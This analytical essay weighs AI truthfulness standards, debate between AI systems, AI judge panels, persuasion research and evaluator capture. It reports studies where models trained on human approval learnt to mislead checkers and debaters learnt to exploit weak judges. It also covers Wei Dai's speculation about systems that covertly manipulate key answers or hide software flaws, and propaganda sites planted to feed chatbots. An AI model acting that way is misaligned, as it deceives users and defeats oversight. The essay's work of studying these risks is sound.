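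AI judges gained less. When no beliefs were planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model solves a coding or logic problem, a critic is free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with letting the first model defend its solution unopposed. The judge's score gave equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what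 the critic said. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken and relied on the critic's word. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings.

One critique provided nearly all the benefit, which would greatly reduce the compute debate needs. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train models, found that adding a rebuttal nearly made up for having a weak judge. An evaluator could reasonably start with a single critique and add rebuttals where its judge is weak.

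Political subjects are harder to test because fewer answers are beyond dispute. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested AI judges on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. A single adviser helped the judges more than a debate did when the adviser was right, but misled them badly when it was wrong. Debate was safer, although the order of the speakers affected some verdicts. An evaluator worried about capture should accept the smaller gain from debate, because a captured adviser would be wrong on the claims that mattered.

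Carro and colleagues also put several AI judges on one case. Seven judges did no better than three, and forcing three copies of the same model to agree reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In seven-judge panels of identical models, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer about twice as often as a wrong one (17% against 9%). In mixed panels, which combined models from different developers and gave them different personas, they abandoned a correct answer less often than a wrong one (11% against 28%). The researchers planted false beliefs in one or two judges on each panel of three, and in three or four on each panel of seven, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to ordinary judges. Still, mixing models seems worthwhile, even though different models share many errors.

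### What persuasive AI does to a human judge

A human who judges debates between AI systems has to resist very good persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports on almost 19,000 text conversations. On questions of British policy, AI systems shifted participants' views 4.6 percentage points further than did 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

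The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote about 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners could barely tell when their partner was making things up. The effects faded, and AI's fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a judge has to rule right after the debate.

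This is a strong reason not to let a human judge rely on one AI adviser. Debate should do better because both sides have the same skill, but a lying debater may still have an advantage if it can invent five claims in the space its opponent needs to refute one. Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuaders without an opponent, so we can't tell from their results how large that advantage would be. At a minimum, a debate for human judges should have a word limit, such as Carro's 100 words a turn, and the judge should discount any claim they can't check against the file.

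Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that developers could decide which positions their models will argue for. If both debaters were copies of a model trained to argue one side of a subject badly, that side would lose regardless of the evidence. Repeating some debates with another developer's model would help reveal such training.

### Public tests of epistemic conduct

Panels and debates judge individual statements. Forethought proposes "epistemic virtue evals" that judge whole systems, which makes them suitable for certification. These open tests would measure qualities such as calibration, clarity and resistance to flattery, with public rankings intended mainly for journalists and others who influence which systems people use.

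A flip test for loyalty changes only the name of the company in a prompt. Suppose company A has built a model, and a tester gives it this pair:

- "Company A's chatbot told a patient to take twice the safe dose. How serious was this failure, from 0 to 10?"
- "Company B's chatbot told a patient to take twice the safe dose. How serious was this failure, from 0 to 10?"

The model answers 4 for A and 7 for B, a gap of 3 in favour of its maker, Company A. A better safety record might partly justify the gap, so the tester gives the same pair to models from developers with no stake. If they average 5.5 and 6.5, their gap is 1, which leaves 2 points of apparent loyalty. The result from one pair could be chance, so a proper test would average hundreds of pairs.

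Sycophancy tests likewise flip the user's stated opinion and check whether the model's answer changes. The tester could ask whether a minimum wage rise reduced employment, first as someone who voted for it and then as someone who voted against it. Nobody has to know the true effect on employment, because the model's estimate shouldn't depend on how the user voted. That makes flip tests unusually useful on contested subjects. But they measure only consistency, so a model that gave both voters the same false answer would pass.

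Calibration tests compare a model's answers with what turns out to be true. A common penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. If a model gives ten claims a 90% chance each and seven are true, its average penalty is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25. If it had said 70% for each, the penalty would have been 0.21, so expressing more uncertainty would have improved its score. Forethought would also penalise hedging that hides a model's actual assessment, which would discourage developers from adding caveats to everything.

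The strictest test is for a "pedantic mode", in which a model tries to avoid even ambiguously false statements. Software lists every claim a careful reader could attribute to the model and checks each against sources. A seller's claim that a product "blocks almost all ultraviolet light" would fail, even if the seller meant only UVB.

Developers could train their models to pass public tests without improving their conduct elsewhere. Forethought suggests changing the test methods from time to time. Keeping the current questions secret would also help, but then outsiders couldn't audit them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each set of questions when a new one replaces it.

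### Planting the evidence

An attacker without access to an AI judge's developer can still influence the judge by publishing falsehoods where it will find them. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* reports that Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, publishes more than three million articles a year. The sites are so hard for people to use that the project suspects they exist mainly to feed AI systems, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming".

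In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, as The Decoder reported. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods more than 33% of the time, and outlets such as The Japan Times spread that figure widely.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both the figure and the explanation. They object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts, worded some to get past safety filters and counted even answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all those citations came in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had covered little. They therefore blame "data voids", or gaps in good coverage, more than deliberate grooming. Their test used only 13 prompts, so it is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

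In 2026, GDI asked AI models about claims that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of their answers, though many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. These rates are compatible with Alyukov's 5% because GDI chose questions with almost no good sources.

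The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), suggests that the covert Pravda network is a small part of the problem. It covers 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their Russian answers, 9.8% of their English ones and 4.0% of their Latvian ones. Pravda accounted for 1% of those citations, and most of the rest were to open Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated.

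A panel of models offers little protection against planted evidence, because five models that search the same web may find the same planted page. Product claims are especially vulnerable because few people write about any one product, such as a company's hat, and the company could supply most of the evidence by setting up a dozen review sites. The evaluator should have people check the evidence before the models see it, and treat a claim as unproven if every source for it leads back to an interested party.

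Blocking sites known to be unreliable is only a partial defence. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers drawing on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The test was too small to show whether fewer answers agreed with the false claims. Whoever keeps the list also gains the kind of power Wikipedia's editors have when they rule on sources.

### What is the trained system trying to do?

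If certificates are valuable, developers will train their systems to satisfy the judge, so the judge's biases can spread to those systems. Evans is not very worried about mild bias, since he expects people to ask AI many questions that have little to do with politics. For example, he thinks only an extremely biased evaluator would be likely to give a biased answer about whether a particular doctor has the right expertise. Users can also probe for bias by asking the system whether a subject is controversial, what might have skewed the answer, what the best opposing argument is, or how it would bet on a concrete version of the question.

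Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked in response what a system trained against a biased evaluator would be trying to do. It probably wouldn't just try to tell the truth, since doing so would sometimes lower its reward. It might learn to advance the evaluator's politics. It could then answer routine questions correctly and manipulate a few important ones, for instance by damaging an opponent's reputation through small distortions in many answers, or by hiding a flaw in infrastructure software that an ally could exploit. Or it might try to tell the truth but reason from very strange assumptions, with effects that are hard to predict.

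The possibilities Dai raises are speculative, but counting biased verdicts can't rule them out. If a judge is wrong on 1% of questions, a system that learnt the truth with a few exceptions and one that learnt to please the judge could both match every verdict. The two systems would differ later, on questions the judge had never seen or couldn't check. There is already some evidence that models learn to please a judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training with a weak AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

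Evans's probing questions would expose a bias introduced carelessly more easily than one introduced by training, because developers could train the system's answers to those questions against the same judge. Evans concedes that bias could affect those answers and that some users won't ask. Asking another developer's system would be a better check, if that system hadn't been trained against the same judge.

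Researchers could test Dai's worry by training two copies of a model, one with an accurate judge and the other with a judge deliberately biased about immigration. They would then compare the copies on subjects where the judges had always agreed, such as medicine and software. If the second copy did worse on those subjects, even a small share of biased verdicts would be a serious defect in an evaluator.

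## The case for setting no truth standard yet

Dai's worry about biased judges was part of a wider argument over whether anyone should set a truthfulness standard while evaluators are still so easy to capture. Kokotajlo thought a captured standard could do more harm than having none. Joe Collman, who writes about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), expected most standards to do net harm even if nobody tried to capture them. Dai claimed more narrowly that we know very little about how to protect any evaluator from capture on questions whose answers take a long time to check against reality.

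### A certificate makes falsehoods easier to believe

Kokotajlo suggests that without a standard, developers might train AI systems to hold people's attention. The systems would say all sorts of things, and people would soon learn that much of it is rubbish. Politicians and executives would then take up the idea of truthful AI and found prestigious "Ministries of Truth", which would train the systems to follow a party line. Where the party line is false, a system would learn either to deceive people or to believe the falsehood. People would trust it more than before because the right ministry had certified it.

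This argument depends on how many falsehoods the standard removes and how much a certificate raises users' trust, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an uncertified system states 50 falsehoods per 1,000 answers and users believe 20% of what it tells them, so they believe 10 falsehoods. If a certificate raises belief to 80%, users of a certified system that states 12.5 falsehoods per 1,000 answers also believe 10. The standard therefore has to remove more than three-quarters of the falsehoods before users believe fewer of them. If a faction picked the remaining falsehoods and each did ten times the damage, the standard would have to remove more than 97.5% to reduce the total damage. But users of the certified system would also believe about 790 true answers instead of 190, a benefit that Kokotajlo's argument leaves out.

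Evans thought Kokotajlo was too confident that people would learn to distrust AI. Systems that constantly state blatant falsehoods aren't very useful, so developers have reasons to make them fairly reliable on everyday subjects. People also trust speakers for bad reasons, such as a witty or expert-sounding style. Human charlatans keep devoted followers despite saying dubious things, and an AI charlatan could experiment far more to find out what works.

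Events since 2021 mostly support Evans. People send ChatGPT billions of prompts a day, so they presumably think its answers are worth something, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments could barely tell when an AI system was making things up. A captured standard would therefore have little healthy distrust to destroy, but it could still increase trust that is already too high.

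Kokotajlo accepted Evans's points about deception, agreed that some regulation was likely anyway, and came to think that regulation inspired by the paper would plausibly be a little better than the default. One of Evans's co-authors added that people should usually fix a problem and then deal with any complacency that follows. That is a good rule when the effects of a fix are easy to undo, but Collman gives a reason to doubt that trust is easy to undo. Companies that trust AI too little lose money and have to change, but too much trust can last because a system that manipulates people may prefer them to prosper while it gains influence over how they use their wealth.

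### Credibility instead of truth

Collman's main objection is that a standard can only measure whether an evaluator, using its own methods, finds a statement credible, not whether the statement is true. He would call a system that rarely states egregious untruths "credible" and reserve "truthful" for one that states only truths. The easiest way to pass is to optimise for the evaluator's verdict, which a system can do without becoming more truthful.

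Jiaxin Wen and colleagues demonstrated something like this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to win human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. People accepted wrong answers more often after the training, by 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming, though the models had not improved at the tasks. The checkers were in a hurry, and an evaluator with outside evidence and random rechecks should do better. But nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, so a developer could produce the same result by accident.

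Collman would not be satisfied even with a perfect evaluator of individual statements, because people can be misled without hearing a falsehood. The hat seller could say, "Dermatologists recommend hats that block ultraviolet light, and this is our bestseller." Both halves may be true, but many customers will wrongly conclude that the bestseller blocks ultraviolet light. A system can also break a false claim into parts. If "P and Q" would be a negligent falsehood and the user already believes P, the system only has to state Q. Several systems could also each supply a part, so none breaks the rule.

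Even hedged statements can mislead, which is a problem for the caveat rule because it treats them as safe. When a system that plainly knows a subject says it has "no idea" about a claim, a listener may reasonably infer that the claim is more doubtful than it is.

Collman compares a truthfulness standard to training a chess program to win without giving checkmate with its queen. The program's opponents would lose about as often, but in different ways. Similarly, a standard that ruled out 95% of manipulative methods might lead a system to use the other 5% more, on users who were less suspicious because the system was certified.

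As a partial remedy, Evans and colleagues suggest letting users ask a system follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would call its last statement misleading. A false answer would itself break the standard. Collman thinks this could work well for certifiers, who can ask persistently during testing. He expects it to work less well after deployment, because most users won't ask, and a system that has enough information about its user can predict when they won't and mislead them then.

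Penalties can also lead developers to make their systems more harmful. Evans and colleagues would punish statements for how false they are, because harm is so hard to trace. Suppose a system makes one large error and one small error per 10,000 answers. The two do equal harm, because users spot the large one more easily, but the large one carries four times the penalty. If halving the rate of one error doubles the rate of the other, the developer can cut its penalty from 5 units to 4 by halving the large errors and doubling the small ones (0.5 × 4 + 2 × 1). Users then face 2.5 equally harmful errors instead of 2, which is 25% more harm. Collman admits that this exact case is unlikely, but his general point holds whenever penalties and harm differ, and it gives companies a respectable excuse to refuse the standard.

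He acknowledges that he has shown only that a standard could make things worse, though he would bet that it would. He thinks the case for standards is strongest in the very short term, while most AI falsehoods are accidents. A chatbot that accidentally gets a drug dose wrong has no hidden aim that it would pursue by other means once corrected.

Collman also describes a failure that can happen without capture. Almost everyone believes, and badly wants to believe, certain falsehoods, which he calls "cherished illusions". A company whose AI system contradicted one would face a public outcry, and he doubts the company would resist the pressure. He expects distributed evaluators to do little better, because their participants share the illusion. If the standard also requires AI systems to be consistent, they will have to adopt further falsehoods to support the first. Societies have escaped such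 illusions by letting a few people publicly say what most others considered false, and a strict standard would deny AI systems that freedom.

### How soon and how clearly reality answers

Dai objected to the examples of decentralised evaluators that Evans and colleagues hoped to copy. Open-source programmers soon find out whether their code works, and prediction markets pay out when an event happens. Neither can handle a question such as what causes differences in outcomes between two groups. Dai thought that without quick, clear feedback, we know very little about how to keep any evaluator, distributed or not, from political capture.

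| Question | When the answer comes | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|
| Does this code run? | Seconds | Almost beyond dispute |
| Will this experiment replicate? | Months or years | Fairly clear, though the original researchers may blame the copy |
| Will this drug pass its trial? | Years | Clear, if the trial fixed its measure of success in advance |
| Does $1,000 a month make people work less? | Years, if someone pays for a trial | Clear for the participants, less so for a whole country |
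| What does a minimum wage do to jobs? | Decades | Disputed, because nobody can run the same economy twice |
| Why do two groups differ in income? | Possibly never | Disputed, including what counts as a cause |

How soon an answer arrives is separate from how clear it is. Everyone could see Zelensky's outfit within hours, but Polymarket's traders still had to guess what its token holders would call a suit. A clear answer in five years is more useful for disciplining an evaluator than a vague one tomorrow, because the evaluator knows its mistakes will eventually show.

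The same subject can contain both kinds of question. Programmers know at once whether code runs, but may not know for years whether it is safe. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library, exposed private data for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

Experts can forecast badly even in fields where the results later show clearly who was right. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists to forecast the results of trials in their own fields. The specialists' average squared error was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time. An evaluator that deferred to them would have approved many overconfident claims. But because the trial results revealed how poor the forecasts were, the evaluator could learn to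 treat any firm prediction about an untested drug as negligent.

Researchers can often predict which published findings will hold up. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled data from four projects in which social and behavioural scientists bet on replications of 103 findings. About half of the findings replicated, and the market prices predicted the correct result 73% of the time. All the findings had already passed peer review, so the betting revealed some of what researchers knew about their reliability that publication had not shown.

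*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports on two decades of political predictions by 284 experts, who did worse than simple statistical rules. On minimum wages, experts hardly have a shared verdict to test. In 2013 the University of Chicago surveyed leading economists on whether a federal minimum of $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third agreed, about a third disagreed and most of the rest were uncertain. A smaller panel drawn from the same economists could have ruled either way, depending on who sat on it.

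### Academia as an evaluator

Dai suggested academia should count as a decentralised evaluator too. Thousands of researchers in separate universities test one another's claims, and a young scientist can make a career by overturning an established result. Even so, critics have long accused academia of left-wing bias. One of Evans's co-authors accepted much of Dai's point but thought that at least some disciplines track the truth fairly well on complex topics.

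*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports an experiment that tested directly for political bias among 158 researchers in 71 teams, who had stated their views on immigration policy. All the teams then used the same data to answer the same question, whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. Their 1,253 statistical models gave results from strongly negative to strongly positive, according to the working-paper version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*. Pro-immigration teams tended to find more positive effects, and anti-immigration teams more negative ones. Other participants scored the methods and gave lower marks to teams with strong views on either side.

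The link to ideology may not be real. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the numbers but traced the result to a coding error, which in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. This objection is serious enough that the original finding can't be treated as settled. It appeared in the same year as the original article, so it is also an example of academia correcting itself quickly.

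The wide range of estimates is more troubling than the disputed link. If competent teams can get opposite answers from one dataset, a faction that appoints the evaluator doesn't have to corrupt anybody. It can appoint researchers whose past results it likes, and they can honestly reach the verdicts it wants.

Using more teams shows the range of results, as the researchers point out in City Journal, but it doesn't correct for a profession whose views lean one way. Half of the participants wanted looser immigration laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones. If views do affect results, the average result across all the teams will lean the same way as the participants.

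In *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (2020), Diego Reinero and colleagues examined 194 psychology articles whose findings others had tried to replicate. Findings with a liberal slant replicated about as often as findings with a conservative one, although there was modest evidence that strongly slanted work of either kind was less replicable. So a left-leaning profession needn't produce unreliable left-leaning results, at least when other researchers can rerun the experiment. The study provides little evidence about subjects where experiments can't be rerun, or about which questions psychologists choose to ask.

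This evidence supports a modest version of Dai's claim. Outsiders have no dependable way to tell whether politics has captured the contested parts of academia, though the evidence doesn't show that it has. A truthfulness standard would give people a much stronger motive to try to capture them.

### Waiting has costs too

The usual reply to all three sceptics is that some standard will appear whether or not anyone designs it carefully. Evans and colleagues thought it plausible that, without careful design, many countries would end up with very low standards. It would be normal to buy AI that puts its owner's goals ahead of the truth, and buying a system that refuses to lie for you might seem foolish or moralistic. They also argued that early norms tend to persist, and that in 2021 few powerful actors yet had a stake in those norms.

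They were right that standards would come, but the field is no longer as open as they described. American contract clauses already require "truth-seeking" models and China has rules on accuracy, so waiting now means leaving those in place without a better-designed alternative. Collman warns against accepting too easily that standards are inevitable, though he agrees that if they are coming, it is worth making them less harmful. He trusts gradual adjustment more than invention. But he also predicts that rival groups will set up their own standards, which will gain influence by appealing to users and serving their sponsors. That seems at least as likely if careful people stay out of setting standards.

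The harm from delay depends partly on how fast AI persuasion improves. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expected slow progress, improving defences, and some but not massive decline in how well people reason together. On that view, there is time to test evaluators before relying on them. By 2026, AI systems could out-argue champion debaters, which makes slow progress look less likely. Most of their effect on listeners faded within months, however.

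Evans also replies that capture comes in degrees and that many AI errors concern uncontroversial subjects. These replies are the best argument against delaying standards on every subject, but they don't support setting one for contested subjects. Some uncontroversial questions also lack public feedback. A tenant who asked an AI system about a flat learns within a year whether renting it was a mistake, but an evaluator finds out only if the tenant reports back.

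### Narrower rules

Kokotajlo's alternative is to ban or regulate AI systems trained to persuade people, especially about politicised subjects. An inspector would check whether the developer rewarded the system in training for changing users' minds, and wouldn't have to decide who was right about a subject such as immigration. Since February 2025, a related rule in the European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm.

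Such a restriction should also reduce falsehoods. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Kobi Hackenburg, special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. Deciding which training counts is difficult. A general ban would remove the hat seller, whose job is to persuade. Ordinary training on user ratings can also teach persuasion unintentionally, as Wen's experiment showed. A ban on explicit political persuasion would be easier to enforce. Someone would still have to decide which subjects are political, but that is a much smaller power than deciding what is true.

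*Risks from AI persuasion* lists some related options, such as limiting people's time with highly persuasive systems, putting warnings on manipulative ones, and giving people AI filters for what they read. Forethought proposes software that highlights sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite. A captured tool of this kind would do less damage than a captured regulator because readers could switch it off or choose another, though the people who most need a filter may be the least likely to install one.

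Another possibility is to penalise only severe falsehoods. This is close to the aim of Evans and colleagues, who want to prevent egregious untruths without forcing AI systems to agree. With a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.3, the UVB claim, which scored 0.1, would not be penalised, but a claim that the hat cures skin cancer still would be. A captured evaluator could still give an inconvenient truth a score of 0.01, but outsiders could expose such a blatant error more easily than a slight bias in a close case. The drawback is that misleading half-truths would go unpenalised, and Collman would expect systems to use more of them.

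A standard could instead cover only subjects with quick, clear feedback, such as code, arithmetic, product specifications and the terms of insurance policies. The evaluator would build a record that anyone could check, and could take on harder subjects if the record was good. This seems the best place to start, though it leaves out politics, where persuasion may matter most. Users may also wrongly assume that a system certified for arithmetic is reliable on immigration. Developers could reduce that risk by attaching the certificate to individual answers, so that an answer about immigration would visibly lack one. Collman would also let users try demonstrations in which a certified system misleads them, since few people read a list of limitations.

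### Trials that could settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that nobody has measured. A blind trial could compare rival evaluators on questions whose answers don't exist yet.

1. The organisers collect several hundred claims that reality will settle within a few years, such as predictions about drug trials, replications and policy experiments.
2. An expert panel, a group of volunteer editors, a bridging system, a market and a panel of AI models each judge every claim.
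3. Hired teams receive money to push the verdicts on some of the claims. The organisers choose the claims and the direction of each push at random, and don't tell the evaluators.
4. When the answers arrive, the organisers compare each evaluator's accuracy on claims that were pushed the wrong way with its accuracy on claims left alone.

Because the direction is random, about half of the pushes would favour the truth, so an evaluator couldn't protect itself just by resisting all pressure. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% would take about 290 claims in each group. Since only half the pushes go against the truth, the trial would need about 870 claims in total. It would estimate roughly what it takes to move one verdict, but it couldn't reproduce a government's years-long effort to place its supporters in an institution.

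The claims should include politically charged ones, because Dai already accepts that evaluators can work on easy ones. A few politically charged questions get clear answers. The American non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and reported in 2024 that they worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. An evaluator that judged claims like that accurately before the results came out, while under pressure from both sides, would deserve some trust on similar questions that nobody can test.

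Organisers could start more cheaply with AI analysts. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gives AI agents the same immigration question as the 71 human teams, and its subtitle calls them "empirically consistent, interpretively vulnerable". *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) tells some AI analysts that they are scientists with strong pro-immigration views and gives others no views. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) instead applies the pressure through the client's request, which comes from a group that works with supporters of more open immigration, supporters of lower immigration, or all sides. Organisers could run the same set-ups on simulated data in which they had planted an effect of known size, so they would immediately know the right answer to a politically loaded question.

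Testing Kokotajlo's and Collman's arguments would require a different experiment, one that measures what users end up believing. Researchers could randomly assign people to one of two systems, both rewarded for changing users' minds, and prevent one system from stating negligent falsehoods. Half of each system's users would see a certificate. If the certificate made people believe misleading answers much more often, Kokotajlo's concern would be justified. If the restricted system's users ended up with beliefs no more accurate than those of the other system's users, Collman would be right that the harm had only moved.

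## Does distribution protect a mechanism from takeover and neglect?

Wikipedia, Community Notes, token-holder votes and panels of AI models spread a verdict over many judges. Their designers hope that a crowd will make fewer mistakes than one person, and that nobody can afford to corrupt enough of its members. Both hopes depend on conditions that real crowds often fail to meet. Even when a crowd meets them, people may not act on its verdicts.

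### Condorcet's theorem and its assumptions

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single judge. Suppose an odd number n of judges vote on whether a claim is true. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, so one judge's error makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is then right with probability

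P(n) = Σ C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k above n/2,

where k is the number of judges who are right and C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick them. If p is above one half, P(n) rises with n and approaches 1. When each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time.

The theorem also implies that a crowd becomes less accurate as it grows if each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, as in a crowd that shares one of Collman's "cherished illusions". If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority verdict of 101 judges is right about 2% of the time.

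Independence is the harder condition to meet. A secret ballot stops judges from influencing one another, but they can still make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes such as shared evidence, concepts and methods.

Suppose the shared evidence is sound for 80% of claims and misleading for the other 20%. Each judge is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading. A single judge is then right 62% of the time, a panel of 11 about 75% and a panel of 101 about 80%. A million judges would still be right only 80% of the time, because the majority would be wrong whenever the evidence was misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more realistic jury theorem in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. Past a certain size, an evaluator gains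 more from better evidence than from more judges. A hostile party can also corrupt the evidence instead of the judges.

### How many judges is a crowd worth?

Statisticians measure the overlap between judges by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they always err together. If a single vote has variance σ², the average of n votes has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the crowd is worth:

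m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.1, 1,000 judges carry as much information as m = 1,000/100.9, or about 10, independent judges. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) points out that m can never exceed 1/ρ if the correlation stays the same as the crowd grows.

| Correlation | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
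| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured whether nine AI models from seven developers made errors independently. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel as a whole was right 72.0% of the time, and its best model 71.8%.

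*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten openly available models on a different test, so the ten provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The loss varies with the models and the task, but both panels provided less evidence than half as many independent judges would have.

Unanimous errors are far more common when advisers' answers are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers would all be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 in the hidden factors behind their answers, they are all wrong on about one in 2,000.

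People may do better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The estimate is rough because it comes from pooled labels, and the same pool supplied the correct answers. The annotators also had no side to take on the sentences they were labelling. Errors would probably be more alike among members of one party or one close-knit editing community.

Discussion can destroy a panel's initial independence. Bertalanič and Fortuna had copies of a model answer hard exam questions, then revise their answers after seeing one another's. Thirty copies ended up with no more variety than one. Teams that mixed three families of small models kept more variety, but Kohli found that models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.39, only slightly below the 0.44 for models from the same developer. An evaluator should therefore collect votes before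 the judges confer, and measure their correlation on questions with known answers instead of assuming that models from different developers are independent. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation would make the nine models worth 3.5 independent judges instead of 2.2. Adding more models at the original correlation would never raise that number above 2.6.

### What it costs to outvote an honest crowd

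The cost of capturing a vote is roughly the number of votes needed times the price of each. If n honest judges vote and a share p of them are right, the truth leads by n(2p − 1) votes. An outsider who adds false votes at a price of c each must overcome that lead, so

cost ≈ n(2p − 1) × c

With 1,000 honest judges, the outsider needs about 800 false votes if 90% of the judges are right, 200 if 60% are right, and only 20 if 51% are right. Distribution therefore protects verdicts best on easy questions, which factions have little reason to attack. A contested question divides the honest judges, so a small bloc can decide the verdict. Bribing an honest judge to switch sides closes the gap by two votes, so the outsider needs half as many bribes as false votes, but the judge might report the offer.

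Fake accounts are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of what sellers charge to get a fake account past a phone check. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* reports average prices of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. If a phone check were the only barrier, 201 false votes at X's price would cost about $20. Attacks on Community Notes cost more per account because contributors need older accounts and lasting phone numbers.

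### One person posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many participants. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) proved that an online system can't reliably prevent this without a central authority that certifies identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

One alternative is to make every applicant do something that uses up resources, such as solving a computational puzzle. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the honest applicant with the weakest computer, so an attacker with 50 times that computer's power can pose as 50 people. The system also has to test everyone at once, or a single machine can pose as many people by solving the puzzles one after another.

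A mechanism could also let existing members vouch for new ones. If it takes ten members to admit someone, an attacker with ten accounts can admit as many more as they like. Even an attacker who can maintain only one identity at a time can present a different one to each group of ten members in turn, gaining 100 accepted identities from 1,000 honest members.

A distributed mechanism may therefore need a single body to decide who counts as a person. That body could invent voters, refuse to recognise opponents or reveal who the judges are. Anonymity would keep the judges' identities hidden, but it lets one person pose as many, as happened on the Croatian Wikipedia. As a compromise, *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, proposes that an issuer check each person once and give them a credential they can use anonymously. This would make the judges harder to identify, but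 people could still rent out their credentials, and a captured issuer could still invent people.

The table shows what an attacker who needs 201 votes against 1,000 honest judges would pay under several entry controls. Only the phone price comes from the market, and the others are assumptions.

| Entry control | Cost to the attacker | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Phone code at $0.10 | $20 | Hardly any protection |
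| Identity check, with real people renting out their identities at $50 each | $10,000 | Someone must run the register |
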